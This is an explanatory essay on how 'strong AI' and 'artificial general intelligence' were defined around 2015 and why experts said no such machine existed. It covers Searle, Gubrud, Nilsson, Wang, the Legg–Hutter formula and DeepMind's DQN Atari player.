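# Strong AI in 2015: how it was defined, why it was said not to exist, and what experts expected

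## What the claim says and where its terms come from

In common usage, strong artificial intelligence, or strong AI, is a machine whose intelligence is about as broad as a human's. Around 2015, researchers often remarked that strong AI did not exist, and almost nobody in the field contradicted them. The remark can mean that nobody had built such a machine by 2015, that nobody was close to building one, or that nobody ever will because such a machine is impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* divides the opposite claim in much the same way, into the views that computers do think, that they can, and that someday they might.

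Hardly anyone in 2015 disputed that strong AI did not exist. People argued about whether it was near and whether it was possible. Even those trying to build general intelligence conceded that nobody had it yet. An early example is Peter Voss, a developer with his own prototype. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) granted that no artificial system had the abilities he wanted, and that this seemed to imply the goal was very hard or impossible. He did not accept that implication, writing that the solution would look rather obvious in retrospect and that existing hardware and software were already good enough. Thirteen years later there was still no such system, which counts against his confidence about the timing but does not show that the goal is impossible.

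Anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible must also think that none existed in 2015 and that none was near, but a person can hold either of those views and still think one possible. Each meaning needs its own kind of evidence. To find out whether a general machine existed in 2015, one examines the systems of that year. Whether one was near is a forecast, and the answer depends on whether "near" means ten years or a hundred. A claim of impossibility needs an argument from principle about what computers or minds are. Later events can refute a forecast, and perhaps a claim of impossibility, but they cannot change what the machines of 2015 could do.

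### The two senses of "strong AI"

A further difficulty is that "strong AI" has two senses. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term as the name of a thesis about minds. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of the computer's role in studying the mind. Weak or cautious AI holds that the computer is a powerful tool for stating hypotheses about the mind more precisely and testing them more rigorously. Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program really is a mind, which literally understands things and has other cognitive states. Strong AI, as he defined it, also holds that the program thereby explains how human beings think. Searle objected only to strong AI, and he argued against it with the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room, which he took to show that running a program is never enough for understanding.

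Strong AI in Searle's sense is a thesis, so strictly speaking it is true or false rather than something that could exist. Searle was not quite consistent about this, since in his abstract he also uses the term for the attempt to create "intentionality" artificially (intentionality is the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something). He held that some machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He allowed that another kind of machine might think too if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's, but he denied that a program could be enough by itself.

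Later writers kept the term but dropped most of the philosophy. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, used "strong AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for machine intelligence at the human level and beyond, defining it by ability. According to Morgan's *Yesterday's tomorrow today* (2018), Searle's distinction spread beyond the philosophy of mind, and people came to use "weak AI" when they were concerned with what a machine does and "strong AI" when they were concerned with what sort of entity it is. In July 2022, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* gave "strong AI" as another name for a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can, and added that some academic sources reserve the term for programs that are sentient or conscious.

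"Weak AI" also came to mean different things. The same Wikipedia article uses it for a program built to solve exactly one problem. Morgan also applies it to general intelligence, as long as one describes only the machine's performance. A computer that could do everything a person can do, but showed no sign of awareness or purposes of its own, would therefore be strong AI by Wikipedia's main definition and weak AI by Morgan's.

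The claim that strong AI does not exist can mean different things, as an example from Searle's paper shows. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he did not, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. If an engineer and a follower of Searle both looked at this program and said, "Strong AI does not exist," the engineer would mean that the program can do very little, while Searle's follower would mean that it understands nothing.

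If someone extended the program until it could discuss any story, learn chemistry and run a factory as well as a capable person, the engineer would take her statement back. The follower of Searle would repeat his and be entitled to, because Searle assumed from the start that his imaginary room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so better performance doesn't affect his point. The two senses also differ for less capable programs. According to Searle, his opponents held that Schank's program already understood its stories. If they were right, strong AI in Searle's sense was true in 1980 of a program that no one would call generally intelligent.

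### Where "artificial general intelligence" comes from

Researchers who cared about ability eventually got their own term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a machine that can learn and perform a very wide range of tasks roughly as humans can. The earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper on what would happen to the military balance between great powers if factories and armies could run without people. Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, prepared it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, and machine intelligence was only part of his subject. He used the term for a system that is at least roughly as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human intelligence at almost any point in industrial or military work, from organising a mine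 to planning a battle.

Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work does not require, so his definition does not depend on Searle's question. For Gubrud it was enough that a machine could replace a human brain in the task, since that alone would let a state build weapons without tired or reluctant workers. He expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to bypass human equivalence as they developed.

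The people who popularised the term seem to have arrived at it independently of Gubrud. According to Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, several researchers had independently decided by 2001 to return to the original aim of AI and to write a book together. Three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Voss, coined "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 for its title. Voss was recalling events he took part in two decades earlier, but his chapter of August 2002 supports the account. Its subtitle includes the phrase "direct path to AGI", and it gives the coming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The book was published as *Artificial general intelligence*, and in their preface Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had never had a name before and that they were giving it one. The term itself was not new, since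 Gubrud had used it ten years earlier, though for a possible future machine rather than a field of research.

They wanted a new name because "artificial intelligence" no longer meant what they had in mind, though it once had. Pei Wang of Temple University gives the history in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction kept up to date since. AI began with the thinking machine as its ultimate goal, and several ambitious projects failed to reach it. In the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream turned to particular domains and special-purpose solutions, partly because researchers had recognised how hard the general problem was. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) gave the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence much the same history in *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, complained in an interview published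 in 2000 that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains", and Goertzel and Pennachin quoted the complaint at the start of their preface.

Wang writes that many in the new group saw AGI as just the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from work on single problems. The "G" also alludes to the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests. Voss reported that outsiders often told him that surely everyone in AI was working on general intelligence, but he thought very few were. He and Jovanović later said that much of the intelligence in a special-purpose system belongs to the programmer, who has worked out the solution and written it down, whereas a general system would have to work out how to solve new problems itself.

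About 40 researchers came to a first workshop in 2006. Annual conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and the group also formed a society. By Wang's account, the group set these up because mainstream AI did not widely share its outlook. At the workshop, Wang and Goertzel already faced objections, including that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that AGI was nothing but hype. By December 2014 the journal had published a survey, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), of what it described as a broad community. The aim was still to build systems with general intelligence comparable to that of humans, and perhaps eventually greater.

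Its members had never agreed on a definition, and wider use of the term has not produced one. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the familiar word creates an illusion of consensus, and they see similar disagreement over "human-level AI" and "strong AI". Fortune (March 2026) still found the term "stubbornly amorphous", though several leading AI companies say they are racing to build AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The claim that no such machine exists, which was common ground in 2015, is now disputed.

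### Narrow AI, deep learning, computationalism and some related terms

The AGI researchers were reacting against *narrow AI*, the usual term for a system that its makers build or train for one task or a small family of tasks. Voss's examples include face recognition, expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules) and search algorithms. Narrow systems can be powerful. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrow, and Voss argued that it won partly for that reason. He wrote that it would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients. Generality reduces efficiency, which helps to explain why a field that needed results moved away from it.

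*Deep learning* is a method that uses artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the layer before, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes on a result. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the desired output over many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Voss and Jovanović date the breakthrough to about 2012, when researchers worked out how to build such networks with massive amounts of data and computing power. Advances in image recognition, speech recognition and translation followed. Most deep-learning systems in 2015 were still narrow, since each had learned the task its makers had trained it for. The large language models of the 2020s, which come from the same method, cover so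 many tasks that many people now treat "AGI" and "language model" as the same thing, which Wang deplores.

*Computationalism* is the view that thinking is a form of computation. A course handout in the MIT Open Learning Library explains that one can implement a program in any substance able to carry it, so if computationalism is true, the right program would think on any hardware that could run it. Strong AI in Searle's sense depends on this view, but AGI as Gubrud defined it does not, because a machine might do all the work of a human mind without having one. A person can therefore reject computationalism and still expect AGI within a decade.

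Three more terms recur in the debates of the time. *Human-level AI* is a machine that matches human performance over a stated range of tasks, which varies widely between authors. Researchers who survey experts use *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, for the system whose arrival they ask about. Its definition changes from survey to survey, so two median dates may refer to different machines. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence*, in his 2014 book of that name, as an intellect far above the human level in virtually every cognitive domain.

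### Why the question became public in 2014 and 2015

Until 2014 few people outside the field used this vocabulary. Deep learning had been improving quickly for two years, and large companies were paying for it. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Legg had co-founded to work on general intelligence. In June newspapers reported that a chatbot had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Wang counts that claim among the events that reopened the argument about what artificial intelligence is. Bostrom's book came out in the summer, and by the end of the year the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had publicly warned about machines that might escape human control. Morgan notes that Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which convenes a panel of experts every five years, also dates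 from 2014. Arakawa and colleagues remarked that year that people outside the field probably imagine something close to human intelligence when they hear "artificial intelligence". These people saw the term used both in articles about photo-tagging software and in warnings about the end of the human race. Researchers who told them that strong AI did not exist were often trying to distinguish such software from the machines in those warnings.

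## How researchers defined general intelligence in machines

Researchers had not settled on a definition of general intelligence by 2015, so those who agreed that no machine had it did not all mean the same thing. Most of the definitions in use at the time fall into four groups, which judge a machine by whether it is conscious, by how much paid work it can do, by the breadth of its abilities and its capacity to learn, or by its score on a mathematical formula. A machine could meet one definition without meeting the others.

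### Consciousness

The neuroscientist Andrew Smart (2015), in *Beyond Zero and One*, asked whether we can build a robot that trips on acid, and argued that if we can't, we haven't really created artificial intelligence. In an essay adapted partly from the book, he explained that a machine must become sentient at some point on its way to human-level intelligence and beyond, or its abilities will stay limited. Smart wrote of "superintelligence" and an "artificial mind", but his claim also applies to strong AI.

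Smart's reason was that coping with new situations takes improvisation, and improvisation takes consciousness. People handle familiar situations automatically. When they have no ready response, Smart argued, consciousness seems to combine their knowledge and brain functions in new ways, letting them represent something they have never experienced. He cited a hypothesis, held by psychologists and neuroscientists since the 1980s, that consciousness evolved because it helps an organism find better ways to behave. He also quoted the philosopher Riccardo Manzotti, who observed that mammals, which we usually take to be conscious, adapt much better as individuals than insects and worms do. (Manzotti and Antonio Chella also concluded that general intelligence requires consciousness, according to Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a collection of chapters by leading AGI researchers.) Smart expected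 that an unconscious machine might far surpass people in a restricted domain, such as planning the use of resources, but would fail as soon as it met a problem outside that domain.

Smart called such a machine a zombie, which is slightly confusing because the zombies of philosophy behave exactly like people and lack only inner experience. They would improvise as well as anyone. Smart was in effect claiming that zombies of that kind are impossible, at least among machines. Searle was willing to grant that a program could give good answers, but Smart denied that the answers would stay good. An unconscious machine that improvised well would therefore refute Smart but not Searle.

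The main objection is that Smart's evidence comes from animals. Consciousness and adaptability may go together in mammals because of how brains evolved, and a machine might improvise by some other means. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of AGI definitions, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart himself make a related argument. They say it is bad practice to settle by definition whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results, because that is an empirical question.

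Smart could reply that he was making a prediction, and he did call it a wager. He also admitted that nobody understands human consciousness or knows how to produce it in a machine. But a prediction about unconscious machines is hard to check without a way to tell which machines are unconscious, and the test he proposed does not help much. In his "Turing-Acid Test", a machine that has already shown itself intelligent must also be able to have a psychedelic experience. He took the signs of such an experience from 1960s LSD research, including a sense of unity and difficulty putting the experience into words. Examiners could detect these signs only through the machine's reports and behaviour, which a machine with no experience might also produce.

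In Smart's definition, consciousness is only a necessary condition. A conscious machine no more intelligent than a mouse would meet it, so anyone who uses the definition still has to say how much the machine must be able to do.

### Paid work

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, was concerned only with what machines can do. In his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", he proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. In the passage that Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart quote, he wrote that AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and that the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. If machines could do 120 of 1,000 listed jobs acceptably, they would be 12 per cent of the way to passing.

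A fraction is more informative than a Turing test's pass or fail, and the machine doesn't have to fool anyone. Jobs are also varied, and employers already have some idea of what counts as acceptable work. Some later surveys asked experts about the arrival of a machine defined by a similar standard.

Nilsson's wording leaves open whether to count tasks or whole jobs. In another passage from the same article, he wrote that human-level AI would mean that most of the tasks people perform for pay could be automated. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) took this passage as a statement of their goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. A machine that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every job, but could not do any job from start to finish, would score 90 per cent if we counted tasks and zero if we counted jobs.

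A more serious difficulty for anyone interested in general intelligence is that a thousand special-purpose programs could together get a perfect score. Nilsson recognized this and argued instead for a single educable system, with a modest set of built-in abilities, that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. However, this was a recommendation about how to reach the goal, and a system that had learned a thousand jobs would get the same score as a thousand programs built for one job each.

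Critics also object that the test leaves out unpaid work. It counts caring for a man when a nurse does it for wages, but not when his daughter does it at home. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart discuss the objection in connection with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and they group Nilsson's test with that definition. One can answer that nearly everything people do without pay, including cooking, teaching and nursing, is also somebody's job, so a machine that could do all the paid jobs would have the abilities that unpaid work requires. This seems right for a machine that can do every job, but it is less convincing for one that can do half of them, because whether it could also do the unpaid work would depend on which jobs those were.

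### Breadth and the ability to learn

AGI researchers mostly tried to define the kind of learner that Nilsson recommended. In a December 2014 survey in the field's journal, Goertzel reviewed definitions drawn from mathematics, engineering and biology. He contrasted narrow systems with ones that can adapt when their goals or circumstances change and transfer knowledge from one context to another.

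Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, defined general intelligence by reference to human performance. Their final goal was a system that could learn, match and possibly exceed that performance across the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities. They adopted, with small changes, John Laird and Robert Wray's list of eight characteristics for the agent, its tasks and its environment, and twelve requirements for the agent's design. For example, the environment must be complex and open, so that the agent cannot rely on a fixed set of objects and events. The agent must have large amounts of diverse knowledge, hold beliefs about things it isn't currently perceiving, and keep learning as it works.

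The requirement that does most to exclude narrow AI is that nobody should have to reprogram the agent for a new task. Laird and Wray had asked for an agent whose structure stayed fixed across all tasks. Adams and colleagues allowed the structure to change, even dramatically, as long as the agent made the changes itself. They applied the requirement to Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson's technology to health care or a call centre, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and have people score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person each time she faced a new kind of task.

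It is much less clear how broad a system's abilities have to be. No human being is good at everything, so "the full breadth" of human abilities describes humanity rather than any person. "General" is also ambiguous. In a 2025 position paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight notions of generality that machine learning researchers use. For instance, a system that can already perform many tasks differs from one that could be trained for any task but has so far learned only a few. Adams and colleagues had already written that human intelligence varies too much for anyone to devise a comprehensive and fine-grained measure, and they offered their lists only as a starting point. Wang and Goertzel wrote that general intelligence need not extend to every possible environment, or always find the correct or best solution.

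These replies are reasonable, but the definitions are still better suited to recognising a finished AGI than to measuring how close a system is to being one. Goertzel similarly thought it might be fairly easy to tell when a machine had reached the human level, for example if a robot graduated from university, but he found measures of partial progress more controversial. Two researchers in 2015 could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether AGI was near.

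Wang's own definition, proposed in 1995, is that intelligence is the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". The definition does not mention human beings. On this view, an intelligent agent has to act and improve even though it never knows everything relevant to its problem and never has the time or memory to consider every possibility. Wang designed his system NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, on this assumption. NARS draws uncertain conclusions from the evidence it has and revises them as more comes in.

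Under Wang's definition, intelligence depends on how an agent adapts, not on how much it can do. A program that has stored the correct response to every situation it will meet shows no intelligence because it never adapts, while a modest program that learns with limited knowledge and resources shows some. Wang was defining intelligence rather than human-level intelligence, so one could agree with him that simple intelligent machines already existed in 2015 without thinking that anyone had built AGI.

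In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter objected to including limited resources in the definition, calling such conditions either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if every possible agent has limited resources, the definition need not mention it. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent merely because they had plenty of resources. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the human.

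Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sided with Wang, arguing that adaptation with limited resources already implies the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted, and also covers how much data and energy a system needs to adapt. Legg and Hutter accepted part of this. They noted that an agent without much intelligence might eventually solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of solutions, and they wanted their measure to reward agents that learn quickly from experience. But they disagreed with Wang about computation, and would give a machine full credit even if it chose good actions only by searching through an astronomical number of possibilities at each step.

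### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. In each of them an individual interacts with surroundings that it doesn't fully know and succeeds to some degree in its aims. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics, and arrived at

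$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one.
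- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Chess belongs to it if we scale the rewards suitably, and so does almost any other game or problem.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1. The environment determines what earns reward, so it also determines the goal.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself can.
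- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards in all the environments after weighting.

The weights must differ because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal positive weights have no finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason in the usual way to do better on average, even if they sometimes fail.

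A toy example with three environments, of complexity 2, 3 and 5 bits, shows the effect of the weights. A generalist agent has an expected reward of 0.6 in each environment. A specialist agent gets the maximum reward of 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's contribution | Specialist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
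| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.01875 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.244 | 0.25 |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist, although it is useless in two of the three environments. Environment A has more weight than B and C together, so an agent that was perfect in B and C but useless in A would score 0.156. The generalist would need to score about 0.62 in every environment to overtake the specialist. The formula therefore measures breadth, but it gives much more weight to competence in simple environments than in complex ones.

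The example exaggerates the advantage of specialising because it has only three environments. The full sum has infinitely many, and an agent that fails in nearly all of them loses a great deal. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low, because chess is complex enough to have a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They ranked it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Researchers therefore cannot use the formula to say that a machine has reached the human level without first finding out how people score.

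Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few added lines, it would go through all possible strings in order, find the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. The extended program might be 11,000 bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Finding a program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists.

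Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so mathematicians keep the definition and test for as many regularities as they can. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents in a similar way, by generating environments at random, seeing how an agent performs in each, and using the length of the program that generated the environment in place of its true complexity. This seems a good answer to the complaint that K is incomputable.

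Another objection remains, which is that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the mathematical version, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose that on another machine environment A takes 5 bits to describe, B still takes 3, and C takes 2. The generalist's score remains 0.244 but the specialist's falls from 0.25 to 0.031, so the generalist now ranks higher even though neither agent has changed.

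Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depended on the choice of reference machine. Replacing one machine with another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, equal to the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, though they admitted that no elegant solution had been found. However, in the same list of the measure's merits, they wrote that it did not depend on any subjective criteria.

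Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for a given reference machine. If one scales down all the weights and gives the freed weight to a single environment, the result still satisfies the mathematical conditions for universal weights. One can therefore give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where one choice of first action brings the maximum reward for ever and any other brings nothing for ever. If AIXI's first action is a bad one, it scores less than 0.001, while any agent that starts with the good action scores more than 0.999. Leike and Hutter used a related construction to show that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its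 score as close to the top as one likes.

Leike and Hutter proved that when the set includes all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would come out ahead on any machine. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards what it does at the point where it differs from its rival, and punishes the rival for ever after. So whenever two agents perform differently somewhere, each does better than the other in some environment, and enough weight on that environment puts that agent first.

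Leike and Hutter accepted that these reference machines should be regarded as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can imitate each other, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. One could accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". Other critics doubt the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for it. The need for unequal weights also does not by itself show that the simplest environments should get the largest weights.

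The formula makes precise the idea that a general agent must do well in environments its makers did not foresee, and it shows why a brilliant chess program is not generally intelligent. However, researchers cannot use it to determine which of two similar systems is more intelligent.

### One machine under four definitions

A hypothetical system does most desk jobs acceptably, including drafting contracts, keeping accounts, writing software and answering customers. It has no body and is not conscious.

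Nilsson's test scores a system by the share of jobs it can do, so the score of a system limited to desk work depends on how many jobs are desk jobs. If 400 out of 1,000 jobs are desk jobs and the system can do 350 of them, it scores 35 per cent. That is a great deal of progress, but the system falls well short of human-level AI because it cannot lay bricks or bathe a patient.

An unconscious machine that did office work would fail Smart's definition because it lacked consciousness. But Smart would also have to explain how it did the work, since office workers constantly deal with odd requests and broken procedures, and he held that no unconscious machine could improvise. He would have to say either that most desk work is more routine than it looks or that his argument about improvisation was wrong. If he gave up the argument, he could still insist on consciousness, but he would need a different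 reason.

By the standards of Adams and colleagues, the number of jobs matters less than how the system came to do them. A system programmed separately for each job is a collection of narrow systems, but one that can learn a job nobody foresaw, as a new employee would, meets their most important requirement. The lack of a body is harder to judge. Their goal refers only to cognitive and intellectual abilities, which seems to let the system qualify, but they based the steps toward that goal on the stages of a child's development, and the earliest stage consists of skills such as reaching, grasping and walking. The test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen does require a body. Wang would want to know whether the system still learns on the job with limited time and information. If it stopped learning once it was released, he would not count its 350 jobs as intelligence.

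Legg and Hutter's formula does not penalize a system for lacking a body or consciousness. An agent may send and receive any kind of signal, and they wrote that they did not care whether it looks intelligent on the inside. But the formula gives complicated environments little weight, so desk jobs add almost nothing to the score. A system that could do desk jobs would score well only if it could also learn a vast number of simpler games and puzzles, including many with no commercial value. It might well be able to, but nobody could say whether it would score higher than a human.

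### What the definitions value

People who know everything about a system can still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, which suggests that their disagreement is not only about facts. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that every definition of AGI rests on a choice about what is worth having. They write that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Health" is another example. Calling a person healthy describes the state of her body and also says that this state is good, so people who disagree about what makes a body good will define health differently. The three researchers identify several such choices in definitions of AGI, including whether to count physical tasks, whether the process matters or only the result, and whether to compare a machine with one person or with many people working together.

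This is easy to see in Nilsson's test, which counts what people pay for. Legg and Hutter believed they had avoided the problem by basing their measure, universal intelligence, on computation, so that it would not depend on any culture or species. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite it as an example of "Presuming Value-Neutrality", their term for the mistake of treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical considerations. The 2024 paper makes the more specific point that Legg and Hutter define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, so a machine rewarded for paper clips could get a very high score by filling the world with them. If a developer instead counted the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, they would try to build a machine that sometimes questions its instructions.

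The critics want researchers to choose definitions openly and to let more people take part. They do not think that definitions should be free of values, or that the choices made so far are mistakes. Their request is sensible, though it does not make every verdict a matter of opinion. Once we have agreed to count paid jobs, people with opposite politics can count them and get the same number. Values matter mainly when we decide what to count, which should depend on why we want to know. A government worried about unemployment has good reason to use Nilsson's fraction and ignore whether the machine feels anything. If we wanted to know whether switching the machine off would wrong it, the fraction would be of little use, and Smart's question about consciousness would matter a great deal.

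## What AI systems could do in 2015

Under any of these definitions, the evidence that no general machine existed in 2015 comes from what people had built by then. Programs had matched or beaten human scores in some video games and one large image-recognition test, and one had beaten a professional Go player. Each could do only what somebody had trained it to do. The closest to an exception was a program for playing video games that its makers presented as a general learner.

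### DeepMind's Atari player

In February 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* a program called the deep Q-network, or DQN, that had learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *From Pixels to Actions*, by DeepMind researchers Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), explained DQN to general readers using Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. People learn the game quickly because they already know how balls bounce, but DQN started without that knowledge. It received only the pixels on the screen, the set of available actions and the score, and it learned by repeating a short cycle.

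1. The program takes the last four frames from the screen, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. These frames are the situation, s.
2. A neural network turns the pixels into one number for each possible action, a. This number, Q(s,a), estimates how many points the player will go on to win if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random in order to discover something better.
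4. The game produces a new situation, s′, and perhaps some points, r.
5. The program adjusts the network's weights so that Q(s,a) moves towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

The last expression adds the points just won to the highest estimate for any action in the new situation, multiplied by γ (gamma). This factor is slightly below 1, so later points count for a little less than immediate ones. Suppose the network's estimate for moving the paddle left is 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick worth one point, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 3.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the program raises its estimate of 2.0 slightly toward 3.97. The target is still partly a guess, but it includes a point the program actually won. Over millions of repetitions, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the rewards that followed.

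DQN also stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Successive frames of a game look nearly alike, and a network that trains only on the latest ones tends to lose what it learned earlier. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that performance got much worse when the researchers switched replay off.

DQN did better than earlier machine learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In more than half of them it reached over 75 per cent of the level of a professional games tester, on a scale where random play is 0 and the tester is 100:

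$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which tested DQN again later that year, lists Breakout scores of 1.6 for random play, 27.9 for the human and 303.9 for DQN. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 100 per cent, DQN scored 1,149 per cent. A few results of this size pull up the average, so the median is more informative. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) gives DQN a mean of 228 per cent across Atari games but a median of 79 per cent. DQN also learned a surprising strategy in Breakout. It dug a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind and knocked out bricks from the back.

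DQN made no progress at Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer searches an underground temple. To score any points, the explorer has to climb down ladders, jump across gaps, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. A player pressing buttons at random almost never does all this in the right order. Until it does, r is zero at every step, and the network can only adjust its estimates towards one another. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists scores of 0 for random play, 0 for DQN and 4,366.7 for the human. Four improved versions of DQN in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also scored 0, although the best more than doubled DQN's score at the shooting game Assault. Researchers later got programs through the first level of Montezuma's Revenge using recorded human play, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark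 in all 57 games of the standard set, including this one.

### A general method and 49 specialists

Kumaran and Hassabis called the work the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". This is a fair description of the learning method, because DeepMind used the same network layout and settings for every game and didn't have to write separate rules for boxing and car racing. IBM's engineers could not have moved Watson from quizzes to health care with so little work.

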